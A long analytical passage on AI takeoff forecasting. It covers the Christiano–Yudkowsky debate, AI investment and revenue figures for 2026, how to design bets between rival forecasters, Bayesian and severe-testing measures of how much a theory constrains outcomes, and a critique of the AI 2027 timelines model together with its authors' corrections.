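They did find one such thing. Christiano explained that by things getting crazy he meant an investment boom. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions before the end. Chipmakers would expand enormously and bid up the prices of their inputs. Soaring valuations would let AI companies put a significant fraction of world output into research, and AI revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said that all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

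Five years later, spending has moved a long way toward Christiano's "trillions". *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) compares the four companies' planned $725 billion with the $410 billion they spent in 2025, for a two-year total of more than $1.1 trillion. These figures are an imperfect measure of research spending, because they include ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses but leave out researchers' salaries and every other company. The 2026 figure was also only planned spending. Christiano's "trillions" is ambiguous too, because he compared it with annual figures and a little later spoke of trillions in cumulative research. The two-year total comes near trillions in cumulative spending. Annual spending is further from that mark, and $725 billion is only about 0.6% of a world output of roughly $120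 trillion.

Revenue is well short of the first trillion dollars. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) relies on a single one. If both reports are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, less than a seventh of that amount. These figures are also run rates, which project recent sales over a full year, not actual annual income. Nvidia's sales for the quarter to late July were $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centres, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026). Adding Nvidia's sales to the total would count some dollars twice, because much of that money is the other companies' capital spending.

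Valuations have risen the most. When Christiano predicted massive speculative rises, Yudkowsky asked whether he meant higher than Tesla or Bitcoin, each then worth less than $1 trillion. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes a company hoping to exceed both of those values. A valuation is not money spent, though. OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion, about 2% of that valuation.

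These numbers do not test the rest of the description. Nvidia's doubled sales could come from higher prices or more chips, so they don't show whether anyone has bid up the inputs. AI revenues have not yet reached the trillions, and no one knows whether they would do so before a takeover.

A week after the first conversation, Yudkowsky gave a rough scale for how much AI spending should count against his view. Once particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, he said, an observer could start to think, weakly, that the world looked a little more like Christiano's. At $10 trillion, the outcome would fit Christiano's view perhaps 20 times better than Yudkowsky's. Amazon's capital budget for 2026 is about $220 billion, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Fortune, July 2026), but that covers the whole company, not one AGI project. The upper end of the scale is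 also unclear, because Yudkowsky seems to have been talking about single projects, whereas Christiano's own estimate of $10 trillion covered all the factories, data centres and research that transformative AI would require. By Yudkowsky's own standard, the spending so far modestly supports Christiano.

It is less clear which of Yudkowsky's beliefs the spending counts against. He expected investment to stay low because regulation would keep AI from earning much, though he allowed for exceptions where a product escaped the regulators, as Bitcoin had. Software turned out to be a large exception. Someone could therefore drop the assumption about regulation and keep the belief in a sudden threshold. Yudkowsky's remark about a prototype off to one side, made about an hour after he called the boom prohibited, is consistent with that revision. The revision would be legitimate, but the same assumption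 supported his forecast of flat growth until the end, so anyone who weakens it should also become less confident of that forecast.

Christiano's forecast that Nvidia's markup will fall looks no better, since Nvidia doubled its sales in a year and doesn't seem to be losing its lead. But sales don't show whether the markup has fallen, and because the forecast has no date, he can still say that the fall is coming.

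### Betting against a portfolio

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout, later criticised Yudkowsky over these conversations. Apart from a bet on when AI would solve mathematical olympiad problems, he wrote, Christiano's attempts to get Yudkowsky to bet had gone nowhere. He concluded that Yudkowsky's models don't constrain what he expects to see from one moment to the next, or as he put it, "the emperor has no constrained anticipations". He contrasted this with his own theory of how AIs acquire values, which he had once abandoned on the spot because of a single result. (He took it back up when he found that he had read the data the wrong way round.)

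Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought this unfair. He said Yudkowsky claims to know more about where AI development will end up than about how it will get there, while Christiano claims to know a lot about both. Yudkowsky had therefore offered to let Christiano list many concrete predictions of smooth progress and to bet against the whole list. Someone who thinks the future is less predictable than Christiano does should expect a good number of those predictions to fail, without knowing which. Turner answered that only Christiano would have to risk specific predictions, while Yudkowsky judged him against a baseline in his own head. He said he would prefer a proposal with rules for settling each question and scores for both men.

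The transcripts support parts of both accounts. Yudkowsky did make offers of this kind. He said he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano described how OpenAI's coding model Codex would develop and he took "literally anything else but that". Cotra came closer to a bet that someone could score. She proposed betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but worried about how Christiano would define a break and what probabilities they would assign, and he named no probabilities himself. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose.

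Bensinger's logic is sound, but the bet tests only Christiano. If Christiano is 90% confident of each of ten predictions and only six come true, he was probably overconfident, whatever his opponent believes. A cautious forecaster with no theory of takeoff could win the same bet, so Yudkowsky winning it would hardly support his threshold. The bet would test both men only if Yudkowsky said how many of the predictions he expected to fail.

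Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky choose ten trends, and Christiano gives each a 10% chance of breaking upward while Yudkowsky gives each a 30% chance. If the trends are independent and exactly one breaks, the result favours Christiano by about 3 to 1. Three breaks would favour Yudkowsky by nearly 5 to 1, and two would barely change the odds. These ratios depend heavily on independence. One new training method could lift seven benchmarks in the same month, and those seven breaks would be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. The list should therefore cover many different areas, and the two should agree beforehand on how to treat breaks with a common cause.

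Someone other than Christiano or Yudkowsky should choose the trends, since Christiano could pick the smoothest graphs he knows and Yudkowsky the most erratic. A break also needs a numerical definition. Christiano later suggested counting how many of ten quantities had a year with four times as much change as any year before. The two would also have to decide whether to plot progress against time or model size, because a company that suddenly spends ten times as much can produce a jump over time without one relative to model size. They would also have to agree on whether stagnation counts as a break. Neither man would have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years, so only upward breaks would help to distinguish their views.

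Yudkowsky foresaw that he and Christiano might end up making the same predictions, because each thinks his own theory fits the ordinary world and so would look up the existing trend and extend it. If Yudkowsky pointed out that AI systems were taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them, he expected Christiano to adopt that trend too, leaving them nothing to bet on. Writing down their guesses before researching the question or seeing each other's answers would partly solve this, and both agreed it would be a fairer contest of intuitions. Yudkowsky also suggested that if one of them endorses the other's prediction and it comes true, neither should gain credit against the other.

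Even a well-run portfolio might miss the point in dispute. Yudkowsky expects trends on published benchmarks to continue, partly because developers aim at the benchmarks. The surprises he predicts would be more likely on tasks that few people were measuring, so a fair portfolio would need to include some of those tasks.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find at least one numerical question. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach their figure first, though he worried that someone might find a niche where existing self-driving technology could earn $10 billion sooner. If they had defined each industry, the question would have been a reasonable but minor entry in a portfolio.

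A portfolio of predictions takes years to settle. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, asked him about predictions he might already have made, from about 2008 to 2015. Yudkowsky accepts in general that such predictions earn credit. He told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like it. But he told Cotra and Christiano that he didn't think he himself knew much about the period before the end.

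Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether expected utility theory, the mathematics of consistent choice, had produced non-trivial predictions. Yudkowsky, who uses the theory to reason about how advanced AI would behave, leaned towards thinking it had, and Ngo leaned against. One reader of their conversation proposed a new prediction about bacteria, which need several resources such as energy and amino acids. If the theory applies to bacteria, they should not burn energy converting one resource into another and straight back. The reader had not seen any experiments on this, so the prediction was made in advance, and a biologist could show it to be wrong. Testing it would teach us very little about takeoff, though, because an AI that improved over decades could be as consistent in its choices as one that improved overnight.

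## Measuring how much a theory constrains

Theories that specify what would count against them can still differ in their risk of being wrong. "World output will grow next year" and "world output will grow by between 3.0 and 3.2% next year" can both turn out false, but the second is far more likely to. Probability lets us measure the difference.

A forecaster has 100 percentage points to divide among the possible outcomes of a question. Someone whose theory could fit any outcome has to spread the points thinly, and so will have given a low probability to whatever happens. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, uses this to explain why scientists are right to prefer simple theories. Simple theories tend to make precise predictions, so when a simple theory and a complicated one both fit the data, the simple one will usually have given those data the higher probability. Scientists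 therefore don't need a special rule against complicated or vague theories.

### An example with five outcomes

Suppose a question about AI progress has five possible outcomes. (The question and all the numbers are invented.) Theory A assigns most of the probability to the first outcome, and theory B spreads it evenly over all five.

| Outcome | Theory A | Theory B | What it does to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
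| The first | 70% | 20% | 3.5 to 1 for A |
| Any one of the other four | 7.5% | 20% | about 2.7 to 1 for B |

A theory's likelihood is the probability it gave to the outcome that actually occurred. Dividing one theory's likelihood by the other's gives the Bayes factor, which is the number in the last column. Multiplying the old odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

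D is the data, and P(D | A) is the probability of the data if theory A is true. Someone who first gives A a 20% chance and B an 80% chance has odds of 1 to 4 on A. If the first outcome occurs, the odds become 3.5 to 4, and A's chance rises to about 47%.

Evidence is easier to add up in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor, so a factor of four is two bits. The first outcome is 1.81 bits of evidence for A, and any other outcome is 1.42 bits of evidence for B. If A is true, the first outcome occurs 70% of the time, so each observation adds an average of 0.7 × 1.81 − 0.3 × 1.42, or 0.84 bits of evidence for A. If B is true, each observation adds an average of 0.77 bits for B. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to 4.3 bits, so two people who began with even odds would need about six independent observations to reach 20 to 1, whichever theory is true.

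They might need more, since six is based on an average. After six observations, the odds will have reached 20 to 1 for A about 74% of the time if A is true, and 20 to 1 for B about 66% of the time if B is true.

The general formula for the average, when A is true, is

Σ P(i | A) × log₂ [P(i | A) / P(i | B)]

where the sum runs over every outcome i. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It depends on how far apart the two forecasts are, and not on how confident either theorist is. Suppose that a theory C also puts 70% on the first outcome and 7.5% on each of the others. C constrains its predictions exactly as much as A does, but the Bayes factor between them is always one, so each observation is worth zero bits. A thousand observations would leave the odds where they started. If C instead put its 70% on the second outcome, an observation would be worth about two bits on average,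 and three would usually be enough for 20 to 1. The *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor were in much the same position as A and C, since their forecasts for the next few years barely differed.

Real observations, such as jumps on several benchmarks, are rarely independent, but MacKay shows how to add up the evidence anyway. The forecaster gives a probability for the first result, then for the second given the first, and so on. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole series. A forecaster who has seen one benchmark jump should give a high probability to a jump on a similar one. If rival forecasters both do this, the second jump hardly changes the odds between them.

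### Theories with adjustable numbers

Theories A and B gave a definite probability to each outcome. A model of takeoff usually contains numbers that its author doesn't know, such as how quickly AI software improves, and it gives a different prediction for each value. To find the probability that the whole model gave to the data, we average over the values, weighting each by how plausible the author considered it beforehand:

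P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

M is the model and θ is its unknown number or list of numbers. P(θ | M) is the prior, the weights assigned to the possible values of θ before seeing the data. The result is the marginal likelihood, which MacKay calls the evidence for the model.

MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4 each time" explains it and predicts 15 and 19 next. A cubic rule, in which each number x is followed by −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, produces the same four numbers but continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. To compare the rules, MacKay treats each as a member of a family. The first family is "add n", where n and the starting number can be any whole numbers from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations gives the observed sequence, so the family's marginal likelihood is about 1 in 10,000. The cubic family has three fractions to choose as well as the starting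 number, and almost all the choices give some other sequence, so its marginal likelihood is only about 2.5 in a trillion. The data therefore favour "add n" by about 40 million to 1, even without a prior preference for simple rules.

When a model has one unknown number and the data narrow it down well, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer as the integral:

P(D | M) ≈ (likelihood at the best-fitting value) × (posterior width / prior width)

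A model's Occam factor is its posterior width (the range of values still plausible after seeing the data) divided by its prior width (the range it allowed beforehand). Suppose one model allows AI software to double in efficiency every 1 to 16 months, and a second allows only 5 to 8 months, with every value in each range equally likely. The data then narrow the doubling time to a range 1.5 months wide, centred on six months. The Occam factor is 1.5/15, or 0.1, for the first model and 1.5/3, or 0.5, for the second. Both models fit equally well at six months, so the data favour the second by 5 to 1. If the data had pointed to twelve months, the second model would have fitted badly and the data would have favoured the first.

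An adjustable number doesn't count against a model if the data leave it as uncertain as before, because its two widths are then the same. MacKay shows this with a picture of a tree that has part of a box visible on either side of the trunk, matching in height and colour. There could be one wide box behind the tree or two boxes that happen to match. The matches in height and colour count heavily against two boxes, and together with two smaller coincidences they make one box about 1,000 times more probable. The two-box theory also has to specify which box is nearer to the viewer, but this doesn't count against the theory because the picture doesn't show which is nearer.

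### What a good fit leaves out

People often judge theories by how closely they fit the data, without any of these calculations. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, call this a mistake. They were writing about psychology, where theories with adjustable numbers often gained acceptance by fitting experimental results closely. They argue that a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, whether those results were ever plausible, and how variable the data are.

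Suppose a gradualist draws a curve passing close to every point on a graph of AI progress. If the curve has enough adjustable numbers to bend sharply, it could have fitted a sudden leap too, so the close fit is no evidence for gradual progress. Even if the curve can't bend sharply, the fit is little evidence when each measurement could be wrong by a factor of three, since the errors could hide a threefold leap. And if the curve rules out only a steady decline in AI, the gradualist deserves no credit for being right, because nobody expected a decline.

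Measurement error is already a problem for one of the most cited records of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It calls this length the system's time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A prediction that no system would pass 30 hours this year would be definite, but those tasks could hardly refute it.

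Roberts and Pashler knew of no lasting theory that had first won support through good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe offered six examples, including Kepler's work on the planets. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accept Kepler's work as good practice, because it was clear how his theory constrained the outcomes and that the data might have contradicted it. They reject the three examples from psychology as flawed.

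Researchers still treat a good fit as evidence for a theory. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues describe a popular theory that a single general factor underlies all kinds of mental illness. Hundreds of studies of it have appeared in about a decade, and most support it by showing that a certain statistical model fits the data well. But that model is known for fitting widely different data sets, so these results may be much weaker evidence than they seem.

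### Checking flexibility in practice

A theorist can find out how flexible a theory is by simulating its predictions before looking at the data. For a forecasting model such as the one behind *AI 2027*, this means drawing a value for each uncertain input from the range the modeller considers plausible, running the model, and repeating this thousands of times. If takeoff lasts under a year in 30% of the runs, one to five years in 40%, and longer in 30%, then no length of takeoff would count much against the model. Statisticians call the distribution of these simulated results the prior predictive. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, recommends using it to judge whether a theory could plausibly have failed its test.

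The next step is to ask how much of what could have happened the theory can reproduce. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, did this for prospect theory, a well-known account of how people value gambles. The version they tested has three adjustable numbers, one for how people value extra money and two for how they distort probabilities. In the experiment they used, people stated the sure sum they would accept in place of each of 25 gambles. The baseline prediction was that people would value each gamble at its average payout. Prospect theory achieved 95% of the largest possible improvement on that baseline.

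They then generated 100 sets of imaginary answers, which were random except that they followed a few basic rules, such as that a better chance of the larger prize never makes a gamble worth less. Prospect theory still achieved 71% of the possible improvement on average. Much of its success with real people therefore came from being flexible enough to fit many possible sets of answers. When Fudenberg and his co-authors removed the number for how people value extra money, the theory's score fell only from 95% to 91% on the real answers but from 71% to 51% on the random ones. They concluded that the removed number had mostly added flexibility.

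The economist Reinhard Selten had earlier proposed a simpler measure, the share of possible data sets that a theory can match exactly. It works well for theories that sort outcomes into permitted and forbidden ones. But a curve with a few adjustable numbers may pass close to nearly every possible data set while matching almost none exactly. Selten's measure would then rate a very flexible theory as very strict.

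Researchers who use prospect theory don't consider all values of its three numbers equally likely, though. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) therefore tests theories together with the values that earlier studies support, without fitting anything to the new data. The equations alone ruled out little, but with the usual values they ruled out most of what people might conceivably have done. With those values, prospect theory kept 66% of the predictive success it had when fitted to the data. A rival theory about people's aversion to disappointment kept only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from fitting.

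The same distinction matters for growth models of takeoff. A model's equations may allow anything from stalled to explosive growth, but someone who publishes them with a narrow range for each input has made a constraining forecast. Critics who call such a model unfalsifiable because its inputs are adjustable are right only if its author never committed to values for them.

Finally, a theory should predict better than a plain trend line. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for AI systems that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and compares three curves fitted to those estimates. A straight line accounts for only 46% of the variation. An exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, accounts for 87%, and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date, accounts for 82%. The hyperbola's fit doesn't favor runaway progress over steady doubling,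 because the exponential fits slightly better and implies no such date. The date also changed a lot when the hyperbola was refitted to resampled data.

Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data from 2025 and finds a coming plateau plausible. An S-curve looks almost exponential until it begins to level off, so early data can't distinguish the two well. METR has since added longer horizons, and predicting those is a better test of each curve than fitting the earlier ones.

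A flexible curve can score better than a simple one even on data that the simple one generated. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) compares a simple formula for Bitcoin's price with a stack of three S-curves that has ten adjustable numbers. The stack scored better on a standard measure that rewards fit and penalizes each adjustable number. The researchers then simulated prices from the simple formula, adding errors that persisted from day to day as they do in real prices, and the stack scored better by an even wider margin. Persistent errors create slow waves, which a flexible curve can follow as if they were part of the trend. AI progress may well have persistent errors too, since a good year for one company's models carries over into their successors. Anyone who claims that a complicated curve beats a simple trend should therefore check how often it would do so on data simulated from the simple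 trend.

Adding constraints can also improve predictions. METR estimates an AI's time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The original method let the steepness of the curve differ between AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that using the same steepness for every AI improves 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

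### Popper's degrees of falsifiability

By one of Popper's criteria, a theory is more falsifiable than another if everything that would refute the second would also refute the first, and some observations would refute only the first. "Takeoff will last less than a year" is therefore more falsifiable than "takeoff will last less than ten years". But this criterion can't rank Yudkowsky's theory against Christiano's, because each rules out things that the other allows.

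Popper's other measure was based on the number of observations needed to refute a theory. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compare it with a similar-sounding measure from machine learning, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Suppose a theory says a straight line can separate the red points on a page from the blue ones. Any two points fit the theory, but three can refute it if they lie in a row and the middle one differs in colour from the others. Popper's measure is the largest number of observations that can never refute the theory, which is two. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which some arrangement can be separated however we colour them. It is three, because a line can separate three points in a triangle under any colouring, but no arrangement of four points can be separated under every colouring.

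The difference reflects two ways of gathering data. Popper imagined a scientist who goes looking for the three points in a row. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that uses the VC dimension, usually assumes that data arrive at random, and estimates how well a rule that has worked so far will work on new data. Its guarantees hold only if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. A theory of takeoff predicts that the future will be unlike the past, so these guarantees are of little use for testing it.

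The comparison does show that counting a theory's adjustable numbers is a poor way to measure its flexibility. Popper thought the count indicated how falsifiable a theory was, and he considered sine waves simple. But a sine wave whose only adjustable number is its frequency can separate any finite set of points on a line by colour, however they are coloured, if it oscillates fast enough. A growth model with one adjustable number could similarly be more flexible than a model with ten.

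### What the numbers depend on

All these measures depend on choices that the data don't settle. Fudenberg and his co-authors originally put prospect theory's restrictiveness, the share of the possible improvement it failed to achieve on randomly generated answers, at 0.29. When they made small changes to how they generated those answers, the figure ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Einsiedler accepts that a theory is restrictive only relative to some set of alternatives. MacKay says much the same about priors, and adds that a model's marginal likelihood is meaningless unless its prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. A prior that treats every doubling time as equally likely, with no upper limit, is not proper.

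A statement of ignorance can be ambiguous. Cotra attributed a "who knows" to Yudkowsky for a gap of anywhere from two hours to two years. If that means every hour in the range is equally likely, the chance of a gap shorter than a month is about 4%. If it means each doubling of the length is equally likely, so that two to four hours is as probable as one to two years, the chance is about 65%. A three-week gap would count strongly against the first version and support the second. Both versions are equally honest, so the theorist has to choose one before the outcome is known.

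The strength of the evidence also depends on how people divide up the outcomes. In the example with theories A and B, suppose the question is worded so loosely that nobody can tell the first outcome from the second. The combined outcome has a probability of 77.5% under A and 40% under B, so its occurrence favours A by less than 2 to 1. If A is true, the average evidence per observation falls from 0.84 bits to 0.42, and the two theorists need about twice as many observations as before.

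A constraining theory can also be false. If the first outcome, to which A gave 70% and B gave 20%, fails to occur three times in a row, the odds shift by a factor of about 19 against A. And since a Bayes factor only compares two theories, the one it favors may also be false. If the first outcome occurs half the time, A would still gain an average of about 0.2 bits per observation on B. After enough observations, someone who had considered only these two theories could become almost certain of A.

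### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed the main alternative to the Bayesian approach. Mayo (2024) holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws, if it had any. To pass such a test, which she calls severe, a claim must fit the data, and there must have been a high probability of a worse fit if the claim were false. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, stresses that being well tested is a different goal from being highly probable, so a severe tester doesn't need to assign a probability to fast takeoff.

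Suppose the first outcome of the question about AI progress occurs in four of six observations. The Bayes factor then favors A over B by about 21 to 1. A severe tester looks at particular claims about how often the first outcome occurs. If it occurred only 20% of the time, as B predicts, there would be a 98% chance of seeing it fewer than four times in six, so the claim that it occurs more than 20% of the time has passed a severe test. But if it occurred 50% of the time, that chance would be only 66%, so the same data are poor evidence that it occurs more than half the time, and therefore poor evidence for A's figure of 70%. The Bayesian comparison between A and B would show this only if it included a third theory.

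*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity assessments don't converge on an answer as data accumulate unless the tester also raises the standard for passing. Assessing severity also requires estimating how often a false theory would pass, which is hard for an event that will happen at most once. The method is more useful for claims about the years before takeoff, when there are many results to test.

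Severe testing is especially useful when theorists have searched for their evidence. Mayo (2025) warns that flexible methods make it easy to find an impressive effect that isn't real. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff checks ten independent benchmarks for a sudden jump, and each has a 10% chance of showing one even if progress is mostly smooth. The chance of finding at least one jump is then 65%, so finding one is not a severe test of fast takeoff. A Bayesian can reach the same conclusion, but only by calculating the probability of the whole search's results, including the nine benchmarks the believer didn't mention.

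## Checking whether a forecasting model's answer comes from its data

A forecasting model can fit past data and produce a definite date even when that date depends mostly on choices its authors made by hand. The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 is a good case because its authors released the code and later answered their harshest critic point by point. It forecasts when takeoff would begin, not how long it would last, but the same checks can be run on a takeoff model.

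### How the model reaches a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) ask when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

Their simpler method extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate (its "80% horizon"). Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three and a half months since the start of 2024. The two forecasters settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months and gave an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2.5 and 9 months.

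Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. They explain the higher figure partly by noting that real projects give less feedback than METR's tasks and that METR timed people who were new to the code they worked on.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland put a 45% probability on exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, 45% on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% on growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were similar. The model then adds some months for the coder to become cheap and fast, and speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research. After thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs, the median date was 2027 for both forecasters.

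### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the superexponential curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turning the verbal description of the curve into an equation.

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. The first n doublings then take

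T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/(1 − r). With T at 4.5 months and r at 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. After t months it is

15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

so each time the remaining wait halves, the horizon grows about 96-fold. For dates after the 45 months are up, the formula returns complex numbers.

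The starting horizon doesn't appear in T/(1 − r), so a curve that began at one nanosecond would reach infinity in the same month. A Reddit user ran a similar test by changing the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median moved because about half the runs use other curves, and on an exponential curve the 36 extra doublings take more than 13 years. The objection therefore applies only to the superexponential runs.

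AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI would be earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer. The whole curve should therefore shift to the right, which makes the predicted date later.

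That is a good answer if AI really is less capable, but it doesn't help with measurement errors. If METR's human testers were slow on every task, all its horizons would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would be unchanged. If the true horizons were a fifth of the reported ones and Lifland's 10-year threshold stayed the same, an exponential curve would reach the threshold about ten months later, but the superexponential curve less than two months later.

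The superexponential curve also reduces the effect of disagreements between the forecasters. Lifland's threshold is about 83 times Jurkovic's, a difference that ought to matter a great deal. Before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research, an exponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73, a gap of more than two years. The superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months, a gap of about eight months.

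The 10% does matter. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15% it would do so after 30 months. The April model nevertheless fixed the reduction at 10% in every superexponential run, with no explanation for the choice, and fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes in all runs. The caption of a graph on the *AI 2027* website gave 15% instead.

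### Six futures from eleven measurements

METR's data contained only 11 systems. To show how little these data constrain a forecast, titotal fitted two upward-bending curves to them, each with three parameters. Both passed close to the points, but the superexponential curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

The critique then sketches six futures, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust. The dates mark when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds.

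| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues at a constant rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, in line with all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
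| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these. The middle of 2026 has passed without any company announcing a superhuman coder, which counts against the first story and against the second on Jurkovic's threshold. The other four are all still possible. AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog.

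### What the authors conceded

The most consequential mistake was in how the code calculated the speedup from AI's help with research. Lifland estimated that AI already made research 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two, which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and add it to the original speed of 1, which gives about 1.9. The code therefore far overstated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder.

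titotal found the symptom by running the model backwards. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were adding between 3% and 30%. Fixing the mistake delayed the median by nine months. AI Futures Project paid titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections they prompted, and a few of the authors' own, Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

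The authors also gave up part of their second, preferred method. Its first step was to estimate when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores for this estimate, but the simulation never used it. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates based on judgement, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the range that the curve gave. The curve also depended on a guess that scores would level off at 2.0, well above the best human's 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI's scores were already near their maximum. AI Futures Project replied that it is reasonable to estimate a ceiling by judgement, which seems right, since human solutions had scored higher than that fit allowed. But the authors agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and dropped it.

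The authors had also circulated a graph of rising horizons that their model had not produced, and two of them had cited new METR results as fitting its curve. They apologised and found a further error in the code that drew it. The mistake was careless, but it did not favour their forecast. They pointed out that the curve showed higher horizons in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked better for them next to a real run.

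### Why they still expect doublings to speed up

On the central dispute the authors moved further from their critic. They now think they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%.

Their main argument is that an AI that beats human coders at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no length at which it starts to fail. If people can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument in their original paper.

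An AI might outdo people on tasks of every length and still succeed less than 80% of the time on enormous ones, since people often fail at those too. AI Futures Project answers this objection with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times as fast. These coders could make 100 attempts in the time allowed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognise a success, they would complete the task 87% of the time. AI Futures Project still considers a very long but finite horizon possible.

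They also argue that later doublings should need less progress because they depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Something like this may already be happening on software tasks where an AI can easily check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that an AI can keep noticing and fixing its errors on these tasks, and that growth in horizons there is already well into the superexponential range. The same post says AIs often fail to recognise their mistakes on other kinds of task, so this is limited support for a curve that covers all coding.

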